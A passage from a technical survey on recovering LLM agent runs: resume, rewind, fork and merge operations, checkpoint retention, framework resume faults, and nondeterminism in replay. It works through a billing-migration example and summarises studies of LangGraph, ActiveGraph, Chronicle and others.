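After early faults of all kinds, a restart needed 22% less energy per correct run than a resume (95% interval 9 to 35%). After late faults, a resume needed 24% less than a restart (10 to 36%). For the rewind, Panigrahy and colleagues give intervals after the two kinds of tool fault:

| Tool fault | Rewind compared with | Energy saved by the rewind | 95% interval |
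|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Restart | 2.9% | −9.7 to 13.2% |
| Early | Resume | 22.5% | 1.1 to 42.6% |
| Late | Restart | 20.2% | 6.8 to 31.2% |
| Late | Resume | 3.6% | −21.0 to 24.5% |

The rewind clearly used less energy than a resume early and a restart late. The intervals for the other two comparisons include zero, so the experiment doesn't show which option uses less energy there. After faults on the model's side, a restart used the least energy early and a resume used the least late. The case for rewinding is that it seldom used much more energy than the best option. Always rewinding would have used 6.5% more energy on average than the best choice for each fault, compared with 15.2% for always resuming and 18.7% for always restarting.

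This advantage did not hold for the two other model families. With Mistral Small (8 tasks) and gpt-oss (12 tasks), always resuming came closer to the best choice than always rewinding did, although Panigrahy and colleagues tested rewinding on these models only with a cleared cache.

Keeping the cache removed 86% (85 to 87%) of the input tokens that the model would otherwise have processed again, but it cut recovery energy by only 8% (6 to 10%), because writing replies, running tools and waiting also use energy. The contexts were short, at most 7,333 tokens. In separate tests of single calls, a cached call used 54% of the energy of an uncached one at 4,000 tokens and 10% near 32,000, so caching should save more energy in long runs.

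The faults in these experiments produced visible errors and were temporary, unlike the wrong unit in the migration. In a smaller test, the tools accepted a wrong step without reporting an error. When this happened early in a run, resuming led to a correct result in 3 of 13 runs and restarting in 12 of 13. The two groups contained different tasks, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that an agent should not continue from a state that contains a silent error.

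In the migration, a rewind can be only slightly less reliable than a restart and still save tokens. The failed attempt has already read 820,000 tokens. A restart brings the total to 1,640,000 and a rewind brings it to 1,574,000, which is 4% less. If a restart succeeds 90% of the time, the rewind has to succeed more than about 86% of the time to use fewer tokens per correct result, ignoring the cache. An operator who doubts that step 11 is free of the error should probably start over.

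### How long to keep checkpoints

A checkpoint only helps if it still exists when someone finds the error. Suppose the harness makes one checkpoint after each step of the migration and keeps the latest 20. After step 40, the oldest is from the end of step 21, well after the error. The harness would have to keep 30 checkpoints to include the last good state, at the end of step 11. Wang and colleagues found that the median delay between fault and symptom was 67% of the run, so a limit that covers only the latest two-thirds of a run would lose the last good state in about half of such cases.

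Spacing checkpoints out works better than keeping only recent ones. If the harness keeps every tenth checkpoint, it has four, from the ends of steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. The operator can return to step 10 and lose only one sound step. With a two-week age limit, every checkpoint from the migration would already be gone if the agent read the wrong unit from its memory a month later.

Keeping the log and deleting only snapshots is simplest for the conversation, notes and memory, unless the law requires otherwise. The log takes up only 0.8 MB for 200 steps, so there is little reason to shorten it. Limits make more sense for copies of files and process memory, which are larger and which the log often can't replace.

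Deleting old checkpoints is riskier when the harness stores only changes, because later checkpoints may depend on earlier ones. LangGraph lets developers delete a whole conversation or prune its older checkpoints, but LangChain warns that pruning may remove records the remaining checkpoints need. If a checkpoint in the chain is missing, the affected part of the state comes back empty without an error message. Developers can avoid this by writing a full snapshot at the oldest checkpoint they want to keep before deleting the earlier ones.

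## Rewind, resume, fork and merge as different operations

An operator can resume a saved history from its end, rewind it to an earlier point and continue from there, fork a second history from an earlier point, or merge two histories into one. These operations differ in how they affect the current position, the steps after the chosen point, and pending work, such as a tool call without a result or an unanswered approval request.

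| Operation | Current position | Later history | Pending work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | Stays at the latest checkpoint | There is none | Continues |
| Rewind | Moves to an earlier checkpoint | Stops counting toward the state | Ends if it began after that checkpoint |
| Fork | Stays put, while a new branch starts at the checkpoint | Counts on the first branch only | Stays with the first branch |
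| Merge | Moves to a new checkpoint that follows both branches | Both histories become its past | Has to finish or end first |

Pending work is the easiest of the three to forget. Suppose that at step 31 of the migration the harness asks a manager to approve the email, and the operator rewinds to step 11 while the request is still open. The harness has to withdraw the request, or the manager may approve it the next morning and send finance a report from the abandoned attempt. After a fork, the request can stay open because the first branch still exists.

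### Two ways to rewind

A rewind can delete the later steps or leave them on another branch. In this drawing, a prime marks a step of the second attempt:

```
Before the rewind    1 ─ … ─ 11 ─ 12 ─ … ─ 40     current: 40

Later steps deleted  1 ─ … ─ 11                   current: 11
  second attempt     1 ─ … ─ 11 ─ 12′ ─ … ─ 40′   current: 40′

Later steps kept     1 ─ … ─ 11 ─ 12 ─ … ─ 40     old branch
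  second attempt              └── 12′ ─ … ─ 40′   current: 40′
```

Deleting the abandoned steps, as Gemini CLI does, is simpler because it leaves only one history, so no program can read those steps by mistake. But the operator loses the evidence of the error, any sound work in steps 12 to 40, and the chance to undo the rewind if step 11 turns out to be the wrong choice.

Rewinding while keeping the later steps is the same as forking and then switching to the new branch. This is usually better for the log if the programs that read it can tell which branch is current.

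### Time travel in LangGraph

LangGraph keeps the later steps. A developer writes the agent as a graph of nodes, which are functions that read the state and return changes to it. LangGraph saves a checkpoint at each step boundary and keeps the checkpoints of one conversation together in a thread. To return the migration to step 11, the operator would:

1. List the thread's checkpoints with `get_state_history` and find the one from the end of step 11.
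2. Call `update_state` on that checkpoint to add "amounts are in cents". LangGraph saves the edited state as a new checkpoint that branches off the old one.
3. Run the graph from the new checkpoint without new input, which starts with step 12.

LangChain warns that `update_state` "does not roll back a thread", because the original history stays intact. It adds that continuing from an old checkpoint creates a new fork in the same thread, even without an `update_state` call.

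LangGraph calls continuing from a checkpoint without an edit "replay", which is misleading. The steps before the checkpoint don't run again, because their results are stored, but all the later ones do, with live model calls and requests to outside services. An auditor who expects a playback of the old run would get a new attempt, and step 31 might send a second email. The agent also repeats its questions to a person. If it asked several, the operator can fork between two of them and change a later answer without repeating the earlier ones.

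The operator can also choose which node LangGraph records as the source of an edit, and the graph then continues with whatever follows that node. If step 12 were its own node, the operator could supply its result, "cents", and the agent would go straight to step 13 without reopening the outdated billing guide.

The points an operator can return to depend on how the developer built the graph. A node can contain its own graph, and by default LangGraph treats this subgraph as a single step. If steps 1 to 20 ran inside a subgraph, the operator could return only to the point before step 1. The developer can avoid this by giving the subgraph its own checkpoints, but only before the run.

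### What forking saves

Forking is also useful when nothing has gone wrong, for example to try several prompts from the same starting point. Li, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGit*, add commit, revert and branch operations to LangGraph for this purpose and count the steps it saves. Suppose a job has n steps and step i has xᵢ options. Trying every combination from the beginning takes

n × x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

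steps. If the harness returns to the last shared checkpoint each time, it runs each distinct step only once:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…xₙ

With four steps and two options at each, this is 30 steps instead of 64. For long jobs of n steps with α options at each, the ratio of the larger count to the smaller approaches n(1 − 1/α), or about n/2 with two options. The formula describes a search through all combinations, so it greatly overstates the benefit for someone who only wants to repair one mistake. It also assumes that every step takes the same amount of work, although later steps usually involve reading more context.

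The experiment used one task, writing a report on research abstracts in four steps, and tried different kinds of prompts for the last three steps. AgentGit finished fastest. It used far fewer tokens than the AutoGen and Agno frameworks, which started over each time, but about as many as plain LangGraph, which could already return to a checkpoint. Li and colleagues attribute the shorter running time partly to running branches in parallel.

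Li and colleagues justify AgentGit partly by claiming that LangGraph deletes later results when it goes back to an earlier state, but according to LangGraph's current documentation, the original history remains. They present error recovery as a use for AgentGit and describe merging with conflict detection, but they tested neither.

### What a resume should guarantee

Even a plain resume can go wrong, because the framework has to determine which completed work is reliable and how to handle an answer that arrives twice. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proposes a "Resume Contract" of six properties and tests five agent frameworks against it.

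| Property | Requirement | A violation in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Recovery starts from the last saved state, or from an equal state recomputed from the log | After a crash at step 20, the agent starts with empty notes |
| Effect exactly-once | An external effect happens at most once per branch, whatever crashes or pauses occur | Finance receives the report twice |
| Fork determinism | If an operator deliberately answers the same question differently on two branches, each branch follows its own answer | The operator changes "dollars" to "cents", and the new branch still uses dollars |
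| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects state in the wrong format instead of saving it | A list of tables contains an empty value that later breaks the history |
| Consume-once | Only one resume can use an approval, and a repeated delivery does nothing | A double click sends two emails |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical logs skip and repeat the same steps | One recovery reloads the customer records and another doesn't |

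Under prefix continuation, a framework may rerun old code as long as it reads the results of earlier effects from the log. Effect exactly-once applies to each branch separately, because an operator who forks a run before an email is sent has asked for the later steps to run again. A framework could satisfy all six properties by refusing every resume, so Khan also requires that a run can eventually finish.

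Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose the manager approves the email and an identical approval arrives a minute later. The framework should do nothing if the network delivered the first message twice, but should start a second branch if the operator wants one with the same answer. Khan proves that no rule can handle both cases correctly when the messages are identical, and that guessing at random fails at least half the time in one of them. A fork request therefore needs a field that marks it as a fork.

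Khan also wrote the contract as a formal model and checked it exhaustively, over 7.4 million states in the larger configuration. This shows that a system can satisfy all six properties at once, but not how any actual framework behaves.

### Five frameworks, five behaviours

To test the frameworks, Khan replaced the agent's work with short Python functions that return fixed values. The main tests call no model, so variation in a model's replies can't affect the results. The tests pause a run, crash it or answer it twice, while a counter outside the framework's state records how often each effect occurs.

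| Framework and version | Main finding |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Ignores a changed answer at an old checkpoint, saves invalid state without an error, and repeats completed work after a crash but not after a pause |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeats the beginning of a step that waits for a person, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeats completed work after a restore, although its documentation promises not to |
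| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Can't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passes the three properties tested, and rejects altered state with an error |

LangGraph's first fault matters most for rewinding. Khan paused a run at a question, answered "true", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "false". The second branch returned the result for "true". LangGraph had stored the new answer but never used it, because an answer already recorded at a checkpoint takes priority over a new one. The same rule makes a repeated delivery harmless, so Khan considers the fault a consequence of the design rather than a slip. The fault also appeared in all 80 runs with two Claude models.

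In CrewAI, a restore ran a completed step a second time. The framework had rebuilt the state from its initial values, so the second run produced the right total again, and an operator who inspected only the checkpoint would have thought the step had run once. If the step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice.

LangGraph ignored a repeated approval if it arrived after the first had finished, but not if both arrived together. When 16 processes resumed the same paused run at once, the approved action happened 16 times in each of ten repetitions. The risk lasts about as long as the approved step takes to run, which can be several seconds if the step calls a model. LangGraph's own tests may miss this kind of problem. A developer reports in the forum post *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* that a store passed those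 tests with the top rating even though it let two processes on one machine write to the same thread at once.

Nine of the ten pairs of frameworks differed on something Khan tested in both. The tenth pair, AutoGen and LlamaIndex Workflows, behaved the same wherever he tested both and differed only in which features they offer, so his conclusion that no two frameworks behaved alike is slightly too strong.

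A storage add-on fixed the ignored answer, but only when it acted as LangGraph read the checkpoint. A check at write time comes too late because LangGraph has already decided what to do before it notifies the storage layer. A similar read-time check stopped simultaneous approvals, but LangGraph makes the same request to inspect a paused run as to continue it. Inspecting a run can therefore use up the approval unless the caller marks the request as an inspection. Khan leaves the approval check off by default.

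DBOS, a general system for long-running programs, passed every test Khan ran on it and has an explicit command for forking at a recorded step. However, it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to continue after receiving an answer.

Khan is the sole author, and the test code and data are private until publication, although the add-on is public. Khan himself reran the tests on a second machine to check that they were repeatable, so this was not an independent check. Several of the failures match bug reports that other developers had already filed, which gives them some independent support. Khan says the results don't show how often the faults occur in practice, and he doesn't claim that the five frameworks are representative or that six properties are enough.

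### Whether the faults are still there

According to Khan, LangGraph 1.2.9 no longer has two faults that appeared in the 1.1 releases, and version 2 of pydantic-graph has dropped the feature for saving and restoring runs.

It is harder to tell whether the ignored answer has been fixed. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in LangGraph 1.1, from March 2026, that stops replays from reusing old answers, but Khan still found the fault in every version he tested from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. The fix and Khan's tests may concern different ways of giving the new answer, since Khan sent it directly to the old checkpoint, while LangGraph's documentation describes letting the question come up again and answering it then.

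LangGraph had reached version 1.2.24 by 20 November 2026. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists fixes in that release to message removal and empty checkpoints, neither of which concerns changed answers. Even if another release has fixed the fault, many installations may still have it. The September download statistics in pepy.tech's *langgraph* (2026) show that version 1.2.9 made up 12% of the quarter's downloads, second only to 1.2.11.

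A forum thread about the JavaScript version, *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, recommends changing an earlier answer either by addressing the new answer to the specific question or by forking with an edited state. Addressing the specific question failed in Khan's tests of the Python version. Forking is probably safer, but an operator should check which answer the agent received before letting it continue.

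### Why merging is harder than forking

A merge creates a state that no agent has been in, and its parts may be inconsistent with each other, whereas a fork starts from a state the agent was actually in.

Suppose the operator forks the migration at step 11 and tells the agent on both branches that the old amounts are in cents. On the first branch, the agent writes a conversion script that divides by 100, so the new database stores 49.99. On the second, it loads 4999 unchanged and edits the invoice program to divide by 100. Either branch alone produces an invoice for $49.99. If the operator merges the first branch's script with the second branch's invoice program, both divide the amount by 100, and the customer gets a bill for $0.50.

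Git would report no conflict here, because the branches changed different files. A test that prints one invoice would catch the mistake. But notes and memories rarely have such a test, so a contradiction between them can remain until an agent acts on both.

One answer is to let the model do the merging. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Git Context Controller*, give an agent four commands:

- COMMIT summarises the work since the last commit and saves it together with the code.
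- BRANCH starts a separate line of work from the latest commit, with its own log and summaries.
- MERGE combines two branches.
- CONTEXT retrieves older material, from the project plan down to individual steps.

The agent decides when to use them. Before a merge, the software retrieves the other branch's history. It then produces a combined summary with an explanation of the merge, updates the project plan and joins the two logs, labelling each entry with its branch. The labels make it easier to trace an error later. But the method has no separate check for contradictions, so the double division would end up in the merged result unless the model detected it while writing the summary.

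The branches are also not fully separate, because they share one project plan. If the agent writes "amounts are in dollars" in the plan, it will read that in a new branch too. BRANCH starts from the latest commit, and no other command makes an earlier commit current. An agent at step 40 could therefore read the summary from step 11 but couldn't return to that step with these commands alone.

Wu and colleagues compared the system with other ways of managing a long context, using six models. These are the results for Claude 4 Sonnet:

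| Method | SWE-bench Verified, solved | Tool calls per problem | BrowseComp-Plus, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68.2% | 48.3 | 67.2% |
| Summary when the context is full | 66.6% | 47.1 | 68.5% |
| Regular condensing ("folding") | 74.0% | 84.1 | 72.0% |
| Git Context Controller | 80.2% | 110.7 | 78.6% |

BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that require many searches. Git Context Controller did best with all six models on both collections, although its lead over folding was sometimes as small as two percentage points. It also made more tool calls than folding in every case, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. The paper gives the context window for these comparisons as 32,768 tokens in the text but 327,000 in the table, so the actual memory limit is unclear.

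To see which parts mattered, Wu and colleagues added them one at a time on SWE-bench Verified:

| Parts in use | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Project plan and COMMIT | 69.1% |
| Also detailed logs and CONTEXT | 75.3% |
| Also notes on the project's structure | 77.8% |
| Also BRANCH and MERGE | 80.2% |

The largest gain, 6.2 points, came with the detailed logs and the means to search them. BRANCH and MERGE together added 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 problems, and the paper gives no error bars. Because the comparison adds both commands at once, it can't show whether merging helped at all, and agents may have benefited only from trying ideas on a separate branch. The experiment supports keeping a detailed, searchable history much more clearly than it supports merging, and it doesn't test returning to an earlier state.

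In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, Abhishek H S and Krishnan (2026) store each step of an agent's reasoning as a Git commit and compare this with a plain file, a vector database, a graph and no memory. Memory improved accuracy only when a new problem was nearly identical to a stored one, and Git was no better at retrieval than the alternatives. They recommend Git for its history, its audit trail and the ability to merge two agents' memories. Their accuracy tests don't show whether a merged memory is free of contradictions.

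A person can also review the result before it takes effect. *GitLake* (2026) describes this approach on Bauplan, a platform for company data, where agents work on branches and the merge is a natural point for human review. Bauplan has run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of branches, which shows that branching works at this scale but not how many bad merges reviewers catch. In the migration, a reviewer who looked only at the changed lines would see two reasonable divisions by 100. To find the mistake, they would have to follow one charge from the old database to the printed invoice.

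## Replay when the model is not deterministic

Developers use "replay" for two operations. In a recorded replay, the harness rebuilds the state from logged model and tool outputs, without calling either again. In a re-execution, it runs the steps again with live calls. A recorded replay of the migration's step 12 always produces "amounts are in dollars", because that sentence is in the log. A re-execution might produce "dollars" or "cents", or the agent might not open the billing guide.

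| | Recorded replay | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What happened? | What would happen now? |
| Source of model and tool outputs | The log | Live calls |
| What a successful run shows | The log contains enough to rebuild the state | The agent can reach this result under present conditions |
| What it leaves open | Whether the agent would act the same way again | How often the agent would reach this result |

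Recorded replays would give identical results even if the model had reached its answer at step 12 by chance, so a hundred matching replays are not evidence that the agent is reliable.

Product names often blur the difference. LangGraph's "replay", for example, re-executes every step after the checkpoint. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, lists what each of its replay modes guarantees and treats resending an old prompt to a hosted model as a new experiment, but its mode names can also mislead. "Exact" mode only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact rerun, such as a random seed on every model call, and doesn't run anything. "Semantic" mode compares the wording of recorded replies, not their meaning.

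A harness can also mix the two operations by accident. An earlier paper on the same recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), tested a mode that reused stored model replies. None of the ten replays contacted a model, but only two finished, because the tool calls still went to the live environment. In a separate check, the replayed program received the stored reply and then tried to open a real network connection to the recorded server. In the later paper, the mode also takes tool results from the record if the tools use MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

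### Why identical requests get different replies

A model computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate piece of code, the decoder, then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that has a 64% chance of looking up an order, a 20% chance of escalating the case and a 14% chance of asking a question. A different pick changes the agent's action and everything after it. Even if each of the migration's last 29 steps had a 95% chance of repeating the recorded choice, independently of the others, all 29 would repeat only 23% of the time.

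Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the most probable token. This removes random sampling, but hosted models still give different replies to identical requests because of rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

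Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question whose replies were identical up to one word. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the replies diverged.

On a shared server, the order of addition depends largely on how many other people are using it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the size of the batch. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control how busy the server is. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero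 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. In a 32-bit format, the deviation was zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the problems got differing replies in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. The 32-bit format roughly doubles memory use and running time, so few providers are likely to use it throughout.

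Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because the usual routines for generating text add in a fixed order for a given batch. The lab's explanation is more convincing, since its change to the routines removed the variation. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are valid under either explanation, because the team varied the hardware and the batch size directly.

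Prompt caching can change the replies to identical requests, even when an agent has a server to itself. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test of 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks, run at temperature zero with one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of the tasks diverged from the uncached run, usually within the first few of about ten requests. This is probably because a server that reads stored values for the prefix does the remaining sums in a different order.

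This matters for rewinding because the restored context may no longer be in the cache. The same rewind could lead to one continuation five minutes after the error and a different one the next morning. The percentages come from small models on two open-source servers and may not hold for large hosted models. In a related test on school mathematics, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. This variation therefore seems to affect which runs succeed more than how many succeed.

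### What determinism costs, and what it leaves out

Operators who run their own servers can get repeatable replies if they accept slower ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the standard server produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds, while the deterministic one took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a shared server, a single request that required determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut its output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) observes that most of the fast routines give a request the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch keeps its shape. It proposes a lower-overhead method that uses scheduling and padding to keep the shape constant.

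Customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider offers. The provider can also update the model or change its hardware, and once it retires the model, nobody outside the provider can re-execute the old run.

Even if the model were repeatable, the agent would not be, because tools give different answers over time. If someone replaces the outdated billing guide before the re-execution, the agent may get the unit right even though the agent has not changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, which uses the tools as they are now, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen responses or a frozen environment. With frozen responses, the experimenter also needs a rule for calls that have no stored response, such as returning an error.

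Khatchadourian also shows that whether runs count as behaving the same depends on what one compares. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In a case with a negative trade price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates to a human. An operator who compared only the decisions would not have noticed that the other two runs did not escalate. The runs used the provider's default temperature, so ordinary random sampling probably explains part of the variation.

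The table below adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list of sources of variation to the migration.

| What can vary | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick of tokens | The decoder picks "cents" instead of "dollars" | Temperature zero, or a fixed random seed |
| Arithmetic | A near tie between the two words tips the other way | Deterministic serving, usually only on one's own server |
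| Model | The provider replaces or retires it | A private copy of the model |
| Context | A memory search returns a different entry | Restore the exact text of the request |
| Tools | Someone updates the billing guide | Recorded responses or a copy of the data |

A seed fixes only the first row. The log can cover the last two rows only if the harness stored the full request and the full tool results.

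### Recorded answers in ActiveGraph

ActiveGraph, the framework from *The Log is the Agent*, doesn't try to make the model repeatable. It records the model's replies and requires only the surrounding code to be deterministic. An agent in ActiveGraph consists of "behaviours", pieces of code that react to a new event, call a model or a tool if necessary, and add further events. Their developers have to follow three rules:

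- A behaviour may not read the clock, draw random numbers or create random identifiers. It takes the time from the event and identifiers from the framework.
- It may not use files or the network except through the framework's own functions for model and tool calls.
- It may not depend on shared data that can change from one run to the next.

ActiveGraph doesn't check these rules in advance, so a violation shows up only when someone replays the run. Recording and replay work as follows:

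1. Before a model call, the framework computes a hash of the whole request: the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
2. It makes the call and logs the response under that key.
3. During a replay, a behaviour that runs again builds its request again. If the key matches one in the log, the framework returns the logged response and makes no call.
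4. If nothing matches in permissive mode, the framework makes a live call and logs the response as a new event in the new run.
5. In strict mode, the framework runs all behaviours again, compares the new events with the recorded ones in order, and stops with an error at the first difference.

A behaviour that writes the current time into a note would pass a permissive replay and fail a strict one. A successful strict replay shows that the code reproduced this run on this occasion, so Nakajima's claim that it proves the run is reproducible is too strong. A behaviour that acts differently at weekends would still pass if the recording and the replay both took place on weekdays. Strict replay also does not test the model, because all the model's replies come from the log.

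To fork a run, ActiveGraph copies the events up to the chosen point, rebuilds the state from them with the logged responses, and makes live calls only after that point. If the operator changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new calls. Both runs keep the same event identifiers up to the fork, so anyone can check that they share an origin. The framework can list the objects and relations that differ between the two runs.

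Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produces an identical log, byte for byte. However, the demonstration uses recorded responses that ship with the software, so it never contacts a model. The identical logs show that ActiveGraph's own code is deterministic in this example, but not how it handles a live model. Nakajima doesn't measure task performance or claim that the design improves it.

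### Correcting one sentence at step 12

Suppose the operator changes the model's reply at step 12 from "amounts are in dollars" to "amounts are in cents", then replays the migration, using recorded answers wherever a key matches.

| Call | What is different | Match in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, steps 1–11 | Nothing | Yes |
| Model, step 12 | Only the reply, which the operator has replaced | Yes, but the replay uses the edited reply |
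| Model, step 13 | The conversation now contains "cents" | No |
| Model, steps 14–40 | The same word, and every new reply since step 13 | No |
| Tool: list the old tables | Nothing | Yes |
| Tool: add up the charges in the new database | The database, but not the request | Yes, with an outdated answer |

One changed word invalidates the recorded model replies for 28 steps, because each request repeats the conversation so far. A later call could still match the recording if its request doesn't include the changed sentence. For example, the agent might send a second model only a column name to translate. Reusing the recorded reply is reasonable there, because the request would be identical.

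If the harness reused the old answers for the changed requests, it would restore the error immediately after the correction. Reusing the recorded reply at step 13, for example, would save "amount_unit = dollars" to memory again. The cache should therefore miss on these requests, and the harness needs new model calls for the continuation to be valid.

The last row of the table is more dangerous because the key does match. In the original run, the total of the new database's charges was 100 times too large. After the correction, the agent makes the same call with the same arguments, but the database now contains different amounts. A harness that matches calls only by key would return the old total, and the agent might look for a mistake that no longer exists. The same problem can occur without any edit if an agent calls a tool before and after a change, since both calls have the same key.

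The safest rule is to use the log only up to the checkpoint. An ActiveGraph fork switches to live execution at the chosen point, and the rewind tool in *AgentRewind* (2026) works similarly. It restores earlier model and tool responses from the log and the files from a saved commit, then runs everything live, starting with a repeat of the model call at the checkpoint.

### When the code changes between recording and replay

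Durable-execution engines such as Temporal let long-running programs resume after a crash. The developer separates the orchestration code, which decides what to do next, from the actions, such as database queries. The engine records the result of each action. After a crash, it reruns the orchestration code from the beginning but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the actions. When the recorded results run out, the program is back where it stopped, and the engine starts performing new actions.

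Unlike a fold, this method reconstructs the state by rerunning the program's own code. This lets developers write an ordinary program, but recovery depends on the code making the same requests in the same order.

Suppose the migration crashes after step 12, and a new release of the orchestration code adds a backup before the step that opens the billing guide. During replay, the code requests a backup, but the next recorded result is the text of the guide. If the engine supplied results in order without checking them, the program would treat that text as confirmation of the backup. The engine therefore has to check that each request matches the record and stop if it doesn't. The developer can then finish the old run with the old release, or write the new code so that runs started before the change skip the backup.

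If the engine checks only that the code and the record both have a model call at the same position, it won't detect a changed system prompt, and the program will get replies recorded with the old one. ActiveGraph compares the whole request, so changing a single word in the system prompt makes every model call a miss.

Developers can look for such problems before a release. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note that Temporal's replay tests run changed workflow code against a recorded history. Their own system applies the idea to agents by recording every model call, tool call and routing decision, then letting the developer choose which run live with new code and which return their recorded results.

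In one of the six test incidents, an agent misreads an order worth about $1,000 as 1,000 shares and sells about $190,000 of stock. The developer then adds a limit to the trading tool. Replaying everything from the record can't test the limit, because the replay returns the recorded sale without running the tool. If the model's faulty request comes from the record and the tool runs live, the test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. This method gave the right result on all six incidents, while replaying everything from the record failed both the old and the new tools.

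Chawla and Koul also introduced 192 small changes into the corrected tools. The partly live tests caught 51, including every change that let the unsafe action through again, and the fully recorded tests caught none. Most of the missed changes had no effect on the recorded input. However, Chawla and Koul simulated the models in these incidents and wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would find in practice.

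Chronicle looks up recorded results by position. The third model call gets the third recorded reply, and the replay stops if the number of calls no longer matches. This suits tests of a tool's code, where the developer wants to reuse the model's old request. In the edited migration, however, later model calls would wrongly get their old "dollars" replies as long as the number of calls stayed the same.

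### Testing whether an edit made the difference

Suppose the operator returns to the end of step 11, adds "amounts are in cents" and re-executes the rest, and every charge comes out right. The correction may have worked, but the agent might have succeeded without it, for example by opening a newer document. If the unedited checkpoint leads to a correct migration 60% of the time, a single replay will probably succeed even if the edit is useless.

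The original failure is a poor comparison because operators mostly rewind runs that have failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, and a second attempt will on average do better whether or not anyone changes anything. A fair test needs new runs from both versions of the checkpoint:

1. The operator restores the checkpoint many times, each time with its own copy of the files and the database, so that one run can't affect another.
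2. Half of the runs get the edit and half don't. The model, tools and settings are the same, and the two kinds of run alternate, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.
3. The operator judges all runs by a rule chosen beforehand, such as "every charge equals the old amount in cents divided by 100".
4. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated effect of the edit.

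Khatchadourian recommends the same approach for future studies: changing one component, keeping the cases and conditions the same, and running fresh trials. These invented results show that the number of runs matters. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the edit had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

| Correct without the edit | Correct with the edit | Probability by chance |
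|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 30% |
| 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 1.5% |
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.5% |

Ten runs of each kind are enough to detect a very large effect, but detecting an improvement from 60% to 90% takes about thirty. Comparisons of two agents' consistency should also use the same number of runs for both. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent which gives the same answer 90% of the time has a 73% chance of giving it in all of three runs, but only a 43% chance of giving it in all of eight.

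Even a clear difference may not have the cause the operator has in mind. The added sentence supplies a fact, but it also draws the agent's attention to the unit. A third group of runs with the sentence "check which unit the amounts are in" would help separate the two effects.

If the model were deterministic and the tools frozen, one run from each checkpoint would be enough to show what happens with that exact text. But a slightly different sentence, such as "all amounts are cents", could lead the agent to act differently, so the operator would still need several runs, each with different wording.

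Re-executing 29 steps sixty times means running 1,740 steps, which is far too much work to repair one migration. For a single repair, the operator can check the charges and doesn't need to know why they are right. The test is worthwhile when the company wants to rely on the edit again, for instance by adding the sentence to the instructions of every agent that migrates billing data.

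## What a rewind restores and what it leaves as it was

If the rewind restored only part of the earlier state, a second attempt from step 11 can fail even with the right correction. The recovery boundary is the set of things a given rewind restores. Anything outside it usually stays as it was just before the rewind, although a crash may have reset some of it.

In the migration, the operator would want a rewind to cover the conversation, working notes, long-term memory and workspace, including its new database. Most products restore only some of these.

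### Three common boundaries

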